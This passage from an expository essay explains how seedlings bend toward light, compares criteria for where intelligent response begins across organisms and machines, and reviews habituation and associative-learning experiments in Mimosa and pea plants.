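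Matton and colleagues describe how the stem then bends. The uneven activity of the phototropins changes the position of transport proteins, which then carry more auxin to the shaded side. Auxin switches on pumps that make the cell walls there more acidic. The acid activates proteins that loosen the walls, and the water pressure inside the cells stretches them. The shaded side becomes longer than the lit side, so the stem curves toward the light. Below a pH of about 4.4, however, the acid limits growth, and nobody yet knows why.

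Ether, once a common surgical anaesthetic, inhibits this bending. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* proposes that ether disrupts the redistribution of auxin. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the seedling has something like consciousness to lose.

### Brightness, gravity and shade

A seedling's response to light from one side depends on how bright the light is and what light the seedling has already been exposed to, so phototropism is not a simple reflex that always produces the same bend. According to *A phosphorylation switch turns a positive regulator of phototropism into an inhibitor*, phot1 alone controls bending toward dim light, while both phototropins, phot1 and phot2, contribute in bright light. A seedling that has grown in the dark has almost no phot2. *Fine tuning chloroplast movements through physical interactions between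 phototropins* explains that this lets the seedling detect even the weakest light as it comes out of the soil. Light then causes the plant to produce phot2, which makes the system less sensitive. This is useful because light just strong enough to guide a seedling is far too weak to feed an older plant.

Temperature and time of day also affect bending. In the experiments on cold, seedlings spent four hours in the dark at either 7 °C or 22 °C, then six hours in blue light at 22 °C. The seedlings that had been kept at 7 °C bent more, but in mutants without phot2 the cold made no clear difference. Matton and colleagues report that green seedlings bend most readily around midday, even under constant conditions.

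Shoots also grow upward in response to gravity, so light from the side gives them two directions to follow. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2015), in *A Unified Model of Shoot Tropism in Plants*, proposed that the tip settles between the two, at an angle from the vertical of

tip angle = angle of the light / (1 + *M*),

where *M* is the shoot's sensitivity to gravity divided by its sensitivity to light. If the light is horizontal, at 90 degrees from the vertical, and *M* is 1, the tip settles at 45 degrees. Brighter light reduces *M*, roughly in proportion to the brightness raised to the power −0.4. Light ten times as bright would therefore lower *M* from 1 to about 0.4, and the tip would lean at 64 degrees. This model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the final tip angles of oat coleoptiles in earlier experiments. It relies on an approximation that works best for small angles, and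 it failed for coleoptiles that started more than 90 degrees from the vertical.

A seedling crowded by other plants bends more readily toward whatever blue light there is. Leaves absorb most of the red and blue light that reaches them but reflect or let through much of the far-red light, which is at the edge of what people can see, so a crowded seedling receives less blue light and relatively more far-red. In green seedlings, two other families of light receptors, the phytochromes and cryptochromes, hold back the bending toward blue light, and shade weakens their effect. Shade also causes the seed leaves to make more auxin, which probably increases the difference between the two sides of the stem.

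### How a shoot knows when to stop bending

A stem must also stop bending at the right time. When its tip first points in the right direction, the lower parts are still leaning. If they respond only to their own angle, they will keep bending and carry the tip too far.

In *Unifying model of shoot gravitropism reveals proprioception as a central feature*, Bastien, Bohr and colleagues (2013) compared how tilted shoots from 11 species of flowering plants return to the vertical. The usual model, in which the shoot responds only to gravity, did not explain the movement. They had to assume that each part of the shoot also senses how curved it is and tends to straighten itself. They called this proprioception, the usual term for people's sense of their own body position.

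Their equation has one term for each tendency:

∂*C*/∂*t* = −β*A* − γ*C*.

*A* is the angle between one small part of the stem and the direction in which the stem should point. *C* is the curvature there, or how quickly the angle changes along the stem. The left-hand side is how quickly the curvature changes over time. The numbers β and γ are the stem's sensitivities to its angle and to its curvature. If the stem leans to the right, the term −β*A* makes it curve to the left. *C* is then negative, so −γ*C* is positive and tends to straighten the stem. The stem reaches a steady shape when the two terms cancel along the whole stem.

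For a stem of length *L*, the outcome depends on the ratio *B* = β*L*/γ, which is high when the stem responds strongly to its angle and only weakly to its curvature. Bastien, Moulia and colleagues (2012), in *Analytical Solution of the Proprio-Graviceptive equation for shoot gravitropism of plants*, solved the equation exactly for a straight stem with a fixed base. If the stem starts out 30 degrees from the vertical, their solution gives these results:

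| *B* | How far the tip swings past the vertical | Where the tip ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not at all | 11° short of the vertical |
| 3 | 0.6° | 1.5° short |
| 10 | 8° | Almost exactly vertical |
| No curvature sensing | 12° | The stem never reaches a steady shape |

With too little curvature sensing, the stem overshoots. With none, it swings 12 degrees too far, then 9 degrees too far the other way, and so on, while the base, which cannot change its angle, curls more and more tightly. With too much curvature sensing, the stem straightens before its tip is upright. A *B* of about 3 is a good compromise because the overshoot is tiny and the tip ends up nearly vertical.

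In 2015, Bastien and colleagues extended the equation to light. An *Arabidopsis* seedling detects light all along the growing part of its stem, so the same equation applies, with sensitivity to light in place of sensitivity to gravity. Grass coleoptiles, however, detect light mainly at the tip. All parts of the coleoptile receive the same signal from the tip, so they all stop bending when the tip points at the light. If light were the only cue, the coleoptile would stop in the right place even without curvature sensing. But it also senses gravity along its whole growing length, so it still needs curvature sensing to settle under ordinary conditions.

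They also filmed 12 wheat coleoptiles lit from one side with blue light. At first each coleoptile curved along its whole length. Then the upper part straightened and the bend concentrated near the base, much as the model predicts. They could not confirm the final shape, because after about ten hours the first leaf broke through the sheath and changed the movement.

Even a two-term equation can produce behaviour that looks skilful. In *Active shape control by plants in dynamic environments*, Oliveri, Moulton and colleagues (2023) modelled a shoot on a device that slowly turns it around a horizontal axis. The simulated shoot settles into a curve that stays still in space while its tissue rotates. It seems to compensate for the rotation, although it has no way of sensing it. Without the curvature term, the shoot never stops circling. The researchers expect the exact curve to be hard to observe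 in real plants, which also respond to other stimuli and do not grow perfectly evenly.

### Evidence that stems straighten themselves

A bent stem might straighten without sensing its curvature, simply because it is springy, like a bent ruler. In *Proprioception drives tension wood formation for autotropic straightening and postural control*, Caulus, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with young poplars. They laid the trees on their sides in spherical chambers with equal light from every direction, so that light could not guide them. Over 10 to 12 days, the stems curved upward in response to gravity. A motor then turned the trees around a horizontal axis about twice a minute, so gravity pulled from a constantly changing direction and could not guide them either.

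The stems kept curving for a few days, then reversed and became almost straight over the following weeks. As they straightened, they formed tension wood, which pulls on a stem as it develops. It formed on the outer, lower side of the curve, where it could pull the stem straight, although botany textbooks had said that it forms on the upper side of a leaning stem. This growth of new wood where it could straighten the stem is strong evidence of an active response to curvature.

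The evidence for seedlings is less direct, because they have no wood to examine for such traces. Seedlings on a similar rotating device straighten after a brief pulse of light has made them bend, but some of that straightening could be springiness. The best reason to think they sense their curvature is that the equation describes their movements well.

Straightening also has to keep up with growth. If a 1 cm piece of stem that curves through 10 degrees grows to 2 cm with the same curvature, it will curve through 20 degrees, and the tip will point in a different direction. Bastien, Douady and Moulia (2014), in *A unifying modeling of plant shoot gravitropism*, calculated that a shoot can control its direction only if it straightens faster than it lengthens. Comparing the model with experiments, they found that growth had a negligible effect on the movement, so the shoots were apparently straightening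 fast enough.

### Feedback, learning and choice

Unlike a bead sinking through water, the seedling has sensors for light and gravity, and apparently for its own curvature. It also has feedback, because bending changes the stem's angle to the light, which changes the signal that causes the bending. It also integrates signals, since how far it bends depends on brightness, gravity, shade and temperature together.

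None of this shows that the seedling can learn. In the equation, β and γ stay the same however many times the stem has bent, so the model explains the movement without assuming that the plant improves with practice. Past conditions can affect how a plant bends, as the experiments on cold show. In *Revealing the hierarchy of processes and time-scales that control the tropic response*, Chauvet-Thiry, Moulia and colleagues describe a "memory process" in how shoots respond to being tilted. But an after-effect is not necessarily learning. A stone stays warm after sunset without having learned anything. Researchers have looked for learning in plants with other experiments, designed for that purpose.

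Bending toward light does not show that a plant chooses between stored alternatives either. A person at a fork in the road can imagine where each path leads before taking one. A shoot lit from the side settles at an angle between the light and the vertical. It can do this by adding together its responses to light and gravity, without storing either direction or comparing where each would lead.

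## Criteria for where intelligent response begins

A seedling that bends toward light has sensors, feedback and some after-effects of past conditions, but its bending gives no evidence of learning or choice. Whether the response is intelligent therefore depends on which of these we require. Eight requirements come up repeatedly in the literature, ranging from any useful response at all to planning. We can see where each one puts the boundary by applying it to the same eight cases: a river, a thermostat, a bending seedling, the bacterium *E. coli*, a digger wasp, a rat, a chess program and a language-model agent. The agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by writing commands, running them and reading the results.

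Many authors in this debate write about cognition or mind instead of intelligence. The philosopher Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, uses "cognition" for the processes by which an organism combines information and adjusts its later responses. She reserves "intelligence" for flexible problem solving when more than one response is available. Other authors draw the distinction differently or not at all, but their criteria can all serve as proposals about where intelligent response begins.

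### Useful responses, feedback and memory

By the least demanding criterion, a response is intelligent if it is adaptive, meaning that it helps an organism survive and reproduce. The plant biologist Anthony Trewavas defends something close to this. According to Rosciglione, he considers an organism intelligent to the extent that it perceives its surroundings, combines the information, changes its behaviour and solves the problems it faces. The best argument for this approach is that it depends on what organisms achieve, not on their parts, so it doesn't exclude plants for lacking neurons. But if any adaptive response is enough, the criterion excludes no living thing. Skin that tans in the sun would pass, as would a stomach that releases acid when food arrives. A river fails because nothing it does is useful to it. A thermostat passes only if "adaptive" can also mean serving the purpose people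 built it for.

A system has feedback control if it measures something, compares the result with a target and acts to reduce the difference. The seedling meets this criterion, but not every adaptive response does. The scales of a pine cone open in dry weather, which helps the seeds to spread, but opening them has no effect on the weather. A thermostat, by contrast, changes the temperature that it measures. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer, although the thermostat has no information about windows. The best reason to take feedback seriously as a criterion is that it copes with disturbances that nobody foresaw.

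However, feedback can look much cleverer than it is. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined toy vehicles with two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, light from the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle steers toward the light. With a few more sensors and connections, its movements would seem thoughtful. The roboticist Barbara Webb uses this example in *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019), a collection of answers by eleven researchers. She would not call any behaviour cognition if it simply follows a stimulus the animal can sense.

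The third criterion is memory of past states. A system that reacts only to the present cannot prepare for what usually comes next. *Engineering Basal Cognition* argues that evolution could favour sensors and brains, even though they use a lot of resources, because stored information helps to predict the environment.

In a loose sense, though, memory is almost everywhere. Many thermostats switch the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so at 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last. A river carves a channel that guides its later flow. Some plants flower only after a long cold spell, so they must retain some trace of the winter. Rosciglione accepts that this is a kind of physiological memory but denies that it implies cognition. In her view, a lasting change counts as learning only if it alters later behaviour in ways that pass separate tests for learning.

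### A bacterium's memory of the last few seconds

*E. coli*, a bacterium about 2 micrometres long, uses a very short memory to find food. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off in a new, mostly random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of a nutrient is rising, so it travels further towards the nutrient than away from it.

The bacterium is so small that the concentrations at its two ends are almost the same, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a close relative. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a uniform solution with more nutrient. For a while the bacteria swam almost without tumbling, although no direction was better than any other.

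The comparison depends on two chemical processes that run at different speeds. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that, when active, sends a signal to the motors and makes the cell tumble. A nutrient molecule that binds to a receptor reduces this activity within a fraction of a second. The slower process is methylation. One enzyme attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, mainly to inactive receptors and so raises their activity. Another enzyme removes the tags, mainly from active receptors. Together the two enzymes gradually bring the activity back to its usual level. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the nutrient concentration over the last few seconds, while the number of bound nutrient molecules reflects the current concentration.

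A simplified model needs only two equations:

*A* = *A*₀ + *m* − ln *c*,

d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*A*₀ − *A*).

*A* is the receptors' activity, *A*₀ is its usual level, *c* is the concentration, *m* is the effect of the methyl groups and *k* is the speed of methylation. At any constant concentration, *m* changes until *A* equals *A*₀. If *k* is 0.2 per second and the concentration suddenly doubles, the activity drops by ln 2, or 0.69, and is back to within 0.1 of its usual level after ten seconds. If ln *c* rises at a steady rate *r*, the activity settles at *A*₀ − *r*/*k*, below its usual level, and the cell tumbles less for as long as conditions keep improving.

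*E. coli* passes the test of memory more convincingly than the river or the thermostat, because it uses stored information to detect whether conditions are improving. But *k* stays the same however often the bacterium makes this comparison, so the model involves no learning.

### Reaching the same goal by other means

In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, James (1918) concluded that the mark of a mind is the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to reach them. He compared Romeo with iron filings. If someone covers the poles of a magnet with a card, the filings press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also takes the shortest path to Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upturned jar, while a frog swims back down and escapes under the rim.

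This criterion is attractive because it separates a goal from a mere result. A river fails it, although it can seem to pass. If a landslide blocks the river's valley, the water rises until it spills over the lowest point and continues to the sea, but in a valley with no outlet it forms a lake and evaporates. James observed that when conditions change, intelligent agents do something different to reach the same end, whereas lifeless things arrive at a different end. A thermostat also fails, because if the heater breaks it can only keep signaling for heat.

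James also mentioned a harder case. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, or often with its left if the right is missing. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Lewes took this as a sign of purpose in the spinal cord. James described their reasoning but declined to say whether it was sound. Anyone who adopts his criterion has to decide, because the frog reaches the same end by other means without a brain.

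Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, apply the criterion to groups of cells. In a newt's kidney, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of a small tube. When researchers produced newts with larger cells, fewer cells formed the same tube. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round on itself to enclose the channel. Pezzulo and Levin also describe tadpoles with eyes that researchers had transplanted to their tails. The eyes connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could use them to learn visual tasks.

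Williams reports in *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions* that researchers repeated a discredited experiment from a century earlier and confirmed that the single-celled pond organism *Stentor roeseli* tries different responses to an irritant in a particular order. It may first bend away or reverse the beating of its hairs, then contract, and finally let go and swim off. This fits James's description, but a fixed list of fallbacks is easy to build, and an office computer that sends a document to a second printer when the first is jammed would fit it too.

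The test is harder if the system must reach its goal by a means new to it, or by first moving away from the goal, as the frog under the jar does. *E. coli* gets round small obstacles, but only through the same random turns it makes everywhere. A fair test for a seedling would be a light it could reach only by first growing away from it, which nothing in the equation for bending would let the seedling do.

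### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp became the standard example of an animal that seems to pursue a goal but is following a rigid routine. A *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect the burrow, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp to ask whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously.

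In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre described the forty repetitions in 1879. He also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps soon began to drag the cricket straight in. The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and each time she gave up the extra visit after at most seven repetitions. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular science book from 1931, reports the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's, but Wooldridge omitted the Peckhams' result.

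Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places around the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So the repetition is fairly common, but not all the wasps behave this way.

The visit to the burrow may also be less foolish than it looks. Brockmann thought it was probably useful because prey can get stuck in the burrow. The biologist Walter Teschner noticed that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, which they have to do before they can pull the prey in. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning. On the seventh attempt she reached the same goal by a new means, dragging the caterpillar to a spot above the entrance,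 holding it back with her legs while she turned, and then pulling it in.

Even the twelve persistent wasps retrieved their prey from 15 different places. They were flexible about getting it to the entrance but not about what they did next, so whether they meet James's criterion depends on which part of the behaviour we test. Digger wasps also have useful memories. Gerard Baerends found that wasps of one species look after several nests at once, and that a single inspection of a nest can affect how much food the wasp brings there for the rest of that day and even the next.

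### Habituation and associative learning

Habituation is a lasting decline, not caused by fatigue, in the response to a repeated harmless stimulus. Its advantage as a criterion is that experimenters can test for it in almost anything that responds. To rule out fatigue, they can present a different stimulus. A tired animal will respond weakly to that too, but a habituated one will respond as usual. Habituation also benefits the animal, which would waste energy and time if it reacted to every harmless disturbance.

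*Stentor coeruleus*, another trumpet-shaped single cell, contracts when someone taps its dish but stops contracting after repeated taps. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that the cell does this with molecular machinery like that in human neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that interfere with making proteins sped up the cells' learning, the opposite of their effect in animals.

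*E. coli* also stops responding to a concentration that stays constant, which biologists call sensory adaptation. This is not habituation, because repetition does not weaken the response. In the model above, a second doubling of the concentration reduces the activity by 0.69, exactly as the first did.

Associative learning is a stricter criterion. An organism must learn to respond to one stimulus because that stimulus has predicted another, as Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that had come before food. Evolution can equip an animal to respond to food, but not to a sound an experimenter chose arbitrarily, so the animal must have learned the connection from its own experience. This is the best argument for saying that intelligent response begins with associative learning.

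In *Where Association Ends*, Loy, Carnero-Sierra and colleagues (2021) reviewed the evidence for associative learning outside the vertebrates. They found more and more cases in many groups of invertebrates, but no adequate evidence in single-celled organisms, despite more than a century of experiments, or in plants, despite recent claims.

Simpler explanations than learning are hard to rule out. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* describes an experiment in which *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, came to avoid a vibration that had accompanied electric shocks. The shocks may have only made the cells more sensitive to everything. To rule this out, experimenters need a second group that receives the same vibrations and shocks at unrelated times. If the second group avoids the vibration just as often, the cells in the first group have not learned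 that the vibration predicts a shock.

Several researchers think the sceptics have been too strict. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, argue for re-examining the old criticisms of Beatrice Gelber's work on conditioning in *Paramecium*. *Cell Motility and Cancer* describes experiments on more than 700 amoebae in which an electric field served as the signal and an attractive chemical as the reward. The experimenters concluded that the amoebae learned the association between the two and later forgot it.

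Samuel Gershman's group has since tested *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the group gave the cells a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After about ten pairs the cells contracted readily at the weak tap, but the response faded with further repetition. We would expect the initial rise if the cells had learned to associate the weak tap with the strong one. General sensitization could also produce a rise, so the result depends on the comparison with cells that received the taps unpaired. If the result holds, Loy and colleagues' conclusion no longer applies to every single-celled organism.

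Chemistry alone gives no reason to rule out such learning. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including that of a neural network. Chis-Ciure and Levin mention simulated gene networks that can be conditioned much as Pavlov's dogs were. Associative learning may therefore need far less machinery than people once assumed.

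Simple associative learning may also be hard to separate from more impressive abilities. The bee researcher Lars Chittka, in the collection by Bayne and colleagues, points out that the same neural circuits can support both simple associative learning and the learning of rules. One such rule is to respond to odour A or odour B, but not to both together. An animal that added up the strengths of its responses could not learn this rule, because each odour alone would have to exceed the threshold for responding, and the two together would exceed it by even more. But a simple model of part of the bee's brain can learn both the rule and ordinary associations. We can still distinguish the two tasks, but we can't assume that the harder one needs a separate, more intelligent part of the brain.

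### Representations that can be wrong

The philosopher Frederick Adams objects that biologists stretch the words "learning" and "decision" when they apply them to cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin list his three requirements for genuine cognition. A system must have internal states that are about something. It must represent things under particular aspects, as a person can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O. And it must be able to represent things wrongly.

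The third requirement, that an intelligent being can be mistaken, goes back to the philosopher Fred Dretske. Smoke is a sign of fire, but if it comes from a machine in a theatre, only a person who infers a fire has made a mistake. The best argument for the requirement is that an intelligent being takes the world to be a certain way, and anything that can do that can also be wrong.

Dretske himself showed how hard the requirement is to apply. Some bacteria in the northern hemisphere use tiny internal magnets to swim toward magnetic north. That direction points partly downward there, so they reach mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. We could say that the bacteria are mistaken about where the safe water is, or that they have correctly detected a magnetic field that this time leads somewhere dangerous.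 The same problem arises when *E. coli* swims toward a chemical that resembles a nutrient but has no food value, and when someone puts a candle under a thermostat.

Learning makes error easier to identify because it gives a signal a definite use. The biologist Niko Tinbergen placed a ring of pine cones around the nest of a bee-wolf, a digger wasp that hunts honeybees. After the wasp had learned to find her nest by the cones, he moved them, and she searched in the middle of the ring at its new location. Because she was using the cones to find her nest, it is natural to say she was wrong about where it was.

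Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to Adams that even tissues have basic representations. In flatworms, a stable electrical pattern determines how many heads the animal will grow after an injury. This number can differ from how many it has now, so the pattern can stand for something that doesn't yet exist. That seems right, but the pattern resembles a thermostat's setting more than a belief, since a setting of 20 °C is not wrong when the room is at 15 °C. Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that tissues sometimes misread such patterns and grow abnormally as a result, which is closer to what Adams has in mind.

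The philosopher Tim Bayne sets an even higher standard, the use of concepts. To meet it, someone who can think that a lion wants to eat her must also be able to think that she wants to eat the lion, and to think about lions when none is there. People clearly meet this standard, but it would be very difficult to test in a wasp.

### Planning and new problems

Webb's criterion for intelligent response is the use of a model, which she explains with a distinction from AI. Suppose that a rat's left turn leads to five pieces of food and its right turn to three. A *model-free* learner stores only a value for each turn, 5 and 3. A *model-based* learner also stores where each turn leads. If someone shows both learners that the food on the left has gone, the model-based learner turns right next time. The model-free learner has to learn from experience that turning left no longer leads to food. If each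 unrewarded left turn reduces the stored value by 10 percent, it goes left five more times before the value falls below 3.

Real rats can use a model. If a rat has learned to press a lever for a certain food, and the food later makes it ill in another cage, it presses less when it returns to the lever, even before pressing has brought it anything unpleasant. The best argument for this criterion is that a planner can adjust without further practice when the world or its own goals change. Webb holds that this is where we can begin to say that an animal knows what it is doing.

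Planning does not guarantee an ability to solve new problems. A chess program looks ahead through a model of the game, often better than any person, but it cannot play an unfamiliar game. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a thirsty person, who can open a refrigerator or ask a waiter, and on a desert island might light a fire to attract a passing ship. A current language-model agent has some of this breadth. It can plan a program that nobody has written before, run it, read the error message and try something else.

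### A recent threshold and the verdicts

Rosciglione combines several of these ideas into a threshold for minimal cognition without consciousness. An organism must combine several signals in a way that depends on context, select flexibly among alternative responses, and retain or use information beyond the immediate stimulus. The whole organism must also adjust in a way that a simple stimulus–response description cannot adequately capture. All four conditions must hold, so ordinary metabolism and growth do not qualify merely by being useful.

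A seedling meets the first condition, since its bending combines several signals. The second is doubtful, because the shoot settles between two directions instead of selecting one. The fourth is the hardest to judge. Two short equations describe much of what *E. coli* does, and one describes much of the seedling's bending, but Rosciglione doesn't say how complicated a description can be and still count as simple. An organism could even drop below the threshold without changing at all, because biologists had found a better equation.

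The table gives a verdict on each case. The chess program has finished any training it had. "In context" means that a language-model agent can learn from what it reads during a task without changes to its underlying network.

| Criterion | River | Thermostat | Seedling | *E. coli* | Digger wasp | Rat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive response | No | By design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By design | By design |
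| Feedback control | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Loosely | Yes |
| Memory of past states | Weak | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same goal by other means | No | No | Not by bending | Weak | Yes | Yes | In chess | Yes |
| Habituation | No | No | Disputed | No | Likely | Yes | No | In context |
| Associative learning | No | No | Disputed | Not shown | Yes | Yes | No | In context |
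| Representation that can be mistaken | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Likely | Likely | Disputed | Disputed |
| Planning or solving new problems | No | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Planning only | Yes |
| Rosciglione's four conditions | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Likely | Yes | Organisms only | Organisms only |

Both disputed verdicts on learning in the seedling are based on experiments with other plants. The dispute about representation in the machines is whether their internal states represent anything for the machines themselves or only for their users.

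Among the living things, the criteria nearly fall into a single order of difficulty. The rat meets almost all of them, the wasp most, and *E. coli* and the seedling only the first few with any certainty. The chess program does not fit this order, because it plans far ahead but cannot habituate to a repeated tap, which a single pond cell can do. A criterion that is hard for an animal may therefore be easy for a machine, and vice versa.

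### Whether a blurred boundary is an arbitrary one

Even with one agreed criterion, we might doubt that there is a real line to find. Pezzulo and Levin point out that every person begins as an egg cell, which seems to be just chemistry and physics, and that embryologists have found no step at which the chemicals suddenly gain a mind. Evolution was gradual too. This suggests an argument from small steps. If something is not intelligent, one tiny change will not make it so. An adult differs from an egg only by a long series of tiny changes, so either the egg already has a little intelligence or any line between the two is arbitrary.

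A boundary can be arbitrary in its exact position while the difference between the two sides is real. No single minute turns day into night, yet the noon sun is about 400,000 times as bright as a full moon. The argument that gradual change leaves no real difference is wrong, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Astronomers define the end of dusk in three ways, with the sun 6, 12 or 18 degrees below the horizon. The choice among them is arbitrary, but it affects only the time around dusk.

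James wrote that "the boundary-line of the mental is certainly vague" and thought that psychologists would learn more by accepting this vagueness than by being pedantic. Pezzulo and Levin prefer to compare systems by the size of the largest goals they can pursue. A bacterium seeks sugar in its immediate surroundings, while a person may work to stabilize food prices over the next century.

But dusk depends only on the height of the sun, while intelligence seems to depend on several things that can vary separately. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge this when they note that a honeybee may navigate over long distances without looking far ahead in time. Drawing the line at planning includes the chess program and excludes *Stentor*, while drawing it at habituation does the reverse. Moving the end of dusk from 6 degrees to 12 never swaps two cases like this, so the choice between criteria matters much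 more than the exact position of the line within one.

One possible answer is that the abilities usually occur together in nature. *A property cluster theory of cognition* treats cognition as a natural kind, a real grouping in the world, which tends to show a cluster of properties that other processes tend to lack. No single property would then be essential, and a few exceptions would not undermine the category. A boundary drawn through a wide gap between the cluster and everything else would hardly be arbitrary. The width of that gap is an empirical question, and recent work on *Stentor* is making it look narrower. Facchin doubts that anyone can identify conditions met by all cognition and nothing else, given the present state of cognitive science. The field's research traditions assume different and often incompatible marks of cognition, and all of these traditions seem worth pursuing.

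The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, another contributor to the collection by Bayne and colleagues, thinks that researchers can work with two standards if they say which one they are using. "Liberals" count as cognitive any process that handles information adaptively and that scientists can usefully model as a computation. "Conservatives" require something like human reasoning. Rooks that drop stones into a tube of water to bring a floating worm within reach meet the liberal standard, but Heyes sees no more reason to credit them with reasoning than to credit rats that press a lever for food. The seedling's bending toward light is cognitive by the liberal standard, because the seedling uses information from light and gravity and a short equation describes the bending well, but not by the conservative standard, because the bending can be explained without reasoning.

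## Whether plants do more than react

We can explain how a seedling bends toward light without assuming that it learns or chooses. Researchers who suspect that plants can do both have therefore tested for these abilities separately, often with methods from animal psychology. In *Learning in Plants*, Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016) review early work by comparative psychologists who looked for habituation and conditioning in plants, and warn that even researchers who study animals have no consistent definition of learning.

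### Dropping a sensitive plant

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within seconds when something touches or shakes it. Folding probably protects the leaves from grazing animals, but it can reduce photosynthesis by up to 40 percent, so a plant that stopped folding after harmless disturbances would gain energy. Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, tested whether plants would stop by letting potted ones slide down a rail and fall 15 cm onto foam. They used 56 plants, half in dim light and half in brighter light, and put each through seven series of 60 consecutive falls in a day.

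The leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and later in the day they stopped closing at all. The plants habituated faster in dim light, where a closed leaf is a greater loss. After the sixth series, the researchers shook the plants for five seconds and the leaves closed again, so the plants were not too exhausted to respond. Ten minutes later, after another 60 drops, the leaves were as open as they had been before the shaking.

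This is good evidence against fatigue but weaker evidence against sensory adaptation. A shake may stimulate the plant's touch sensors differently from a fall, so the sensors could have stopped responding to falls and still detected the shake.

A memory that lasted for days would be much harder to explain by tired sensors. After six days, the plants in dim light seemed to have kept the whole effect, while those in brighter light had lost some of it. Plants that were moved from dim to brighter light still seemed to have it after 28 days. But the researchers measured the leaves only at the end of each series of drops. Since untrained leaves start reopening after a few drops, a plant that had forgotten everything could have habituated again before anyone measured it. Gagliano and colleagues admit they can't rule this out for the six-day test, although they noticed that some plants no longer closed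 fully and that others reopened after only two or three drops.

The 28-day result has the same problem. After the first series of the new test, the leaves were about as open as at the end of training. But they were also about as open after the first series a month earlier, when the plants had no previous training to remember. The change of light also makes the comparison harder, because leaves reopen less fully in brighter light. Measuring the response to the first drop would have been a better test.

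*Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli* (2021) reports an experiment with wild *Mimosa* in Costa Rica that avoids part of this difficulty. The plants habituated to very light touches but not to simulated damage to their leaves. Plants that had received the touches 15 days earlier habituated faster the second time, which suggests that some effect of the earlier touches had lasted. Two quite different experiments now support habituation within a day. A memory of two weeks or more is plausible but less certain.

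In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) tested whether *Mimosa* can keep track of a number of events. They repeatedly gave plants two days with light followed by one without. Eventually the plants moved more in the dark hours before a day with light than in those before a day without. The plants might have been counting days, or their internal clock might have settled into a three-day rhythm. To separate these explanations, Vishton and Bartosh changed the length of the days, and they concluded that the number of events mattered. That would be a surprising ability, and other laboratories need to repeat the experiment before we rely on it.

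### A pea seedling in a maze

Associative learning is a harder test than habituation. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, adapted Pavlov's method for pea seedlings, with blue light in place of food and a breeze from a small fan in place of the sound. Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, the fan blew for 90 minutes, and an hour after it started, the light came on for 60 minutes. The fan and the light were always on the same arm of the Y for half the seedlings and on opposite arms for the rest. The researchers kept changing which arm was lit, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would appear.

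By the fourth day the seedlings had nearly reached the fork. The researchers then ran the fan without the light for 26 of them, placing it so that it signalled light in the arm that had not been lit last. A seedling following this signal would therefore grow into the opposite arm from one growing toward the last light. The remaining 19 seedlings had neither fan nor light that day.

All 19 of those controls grew into the arm where the light had last shone. Of the 26 seedlings with the fan, 17 grew into the other arm. These included 8 of the 13 that had fan and light on the same arm, and 9 of the 13 that had them on opposite arms. A second experiment gave a similar result, 11 out of 18, for seedlings trained during their normal daytime. Seedlings trained at other times showed no learning, but their controls did not reliably grow toward the last light either.

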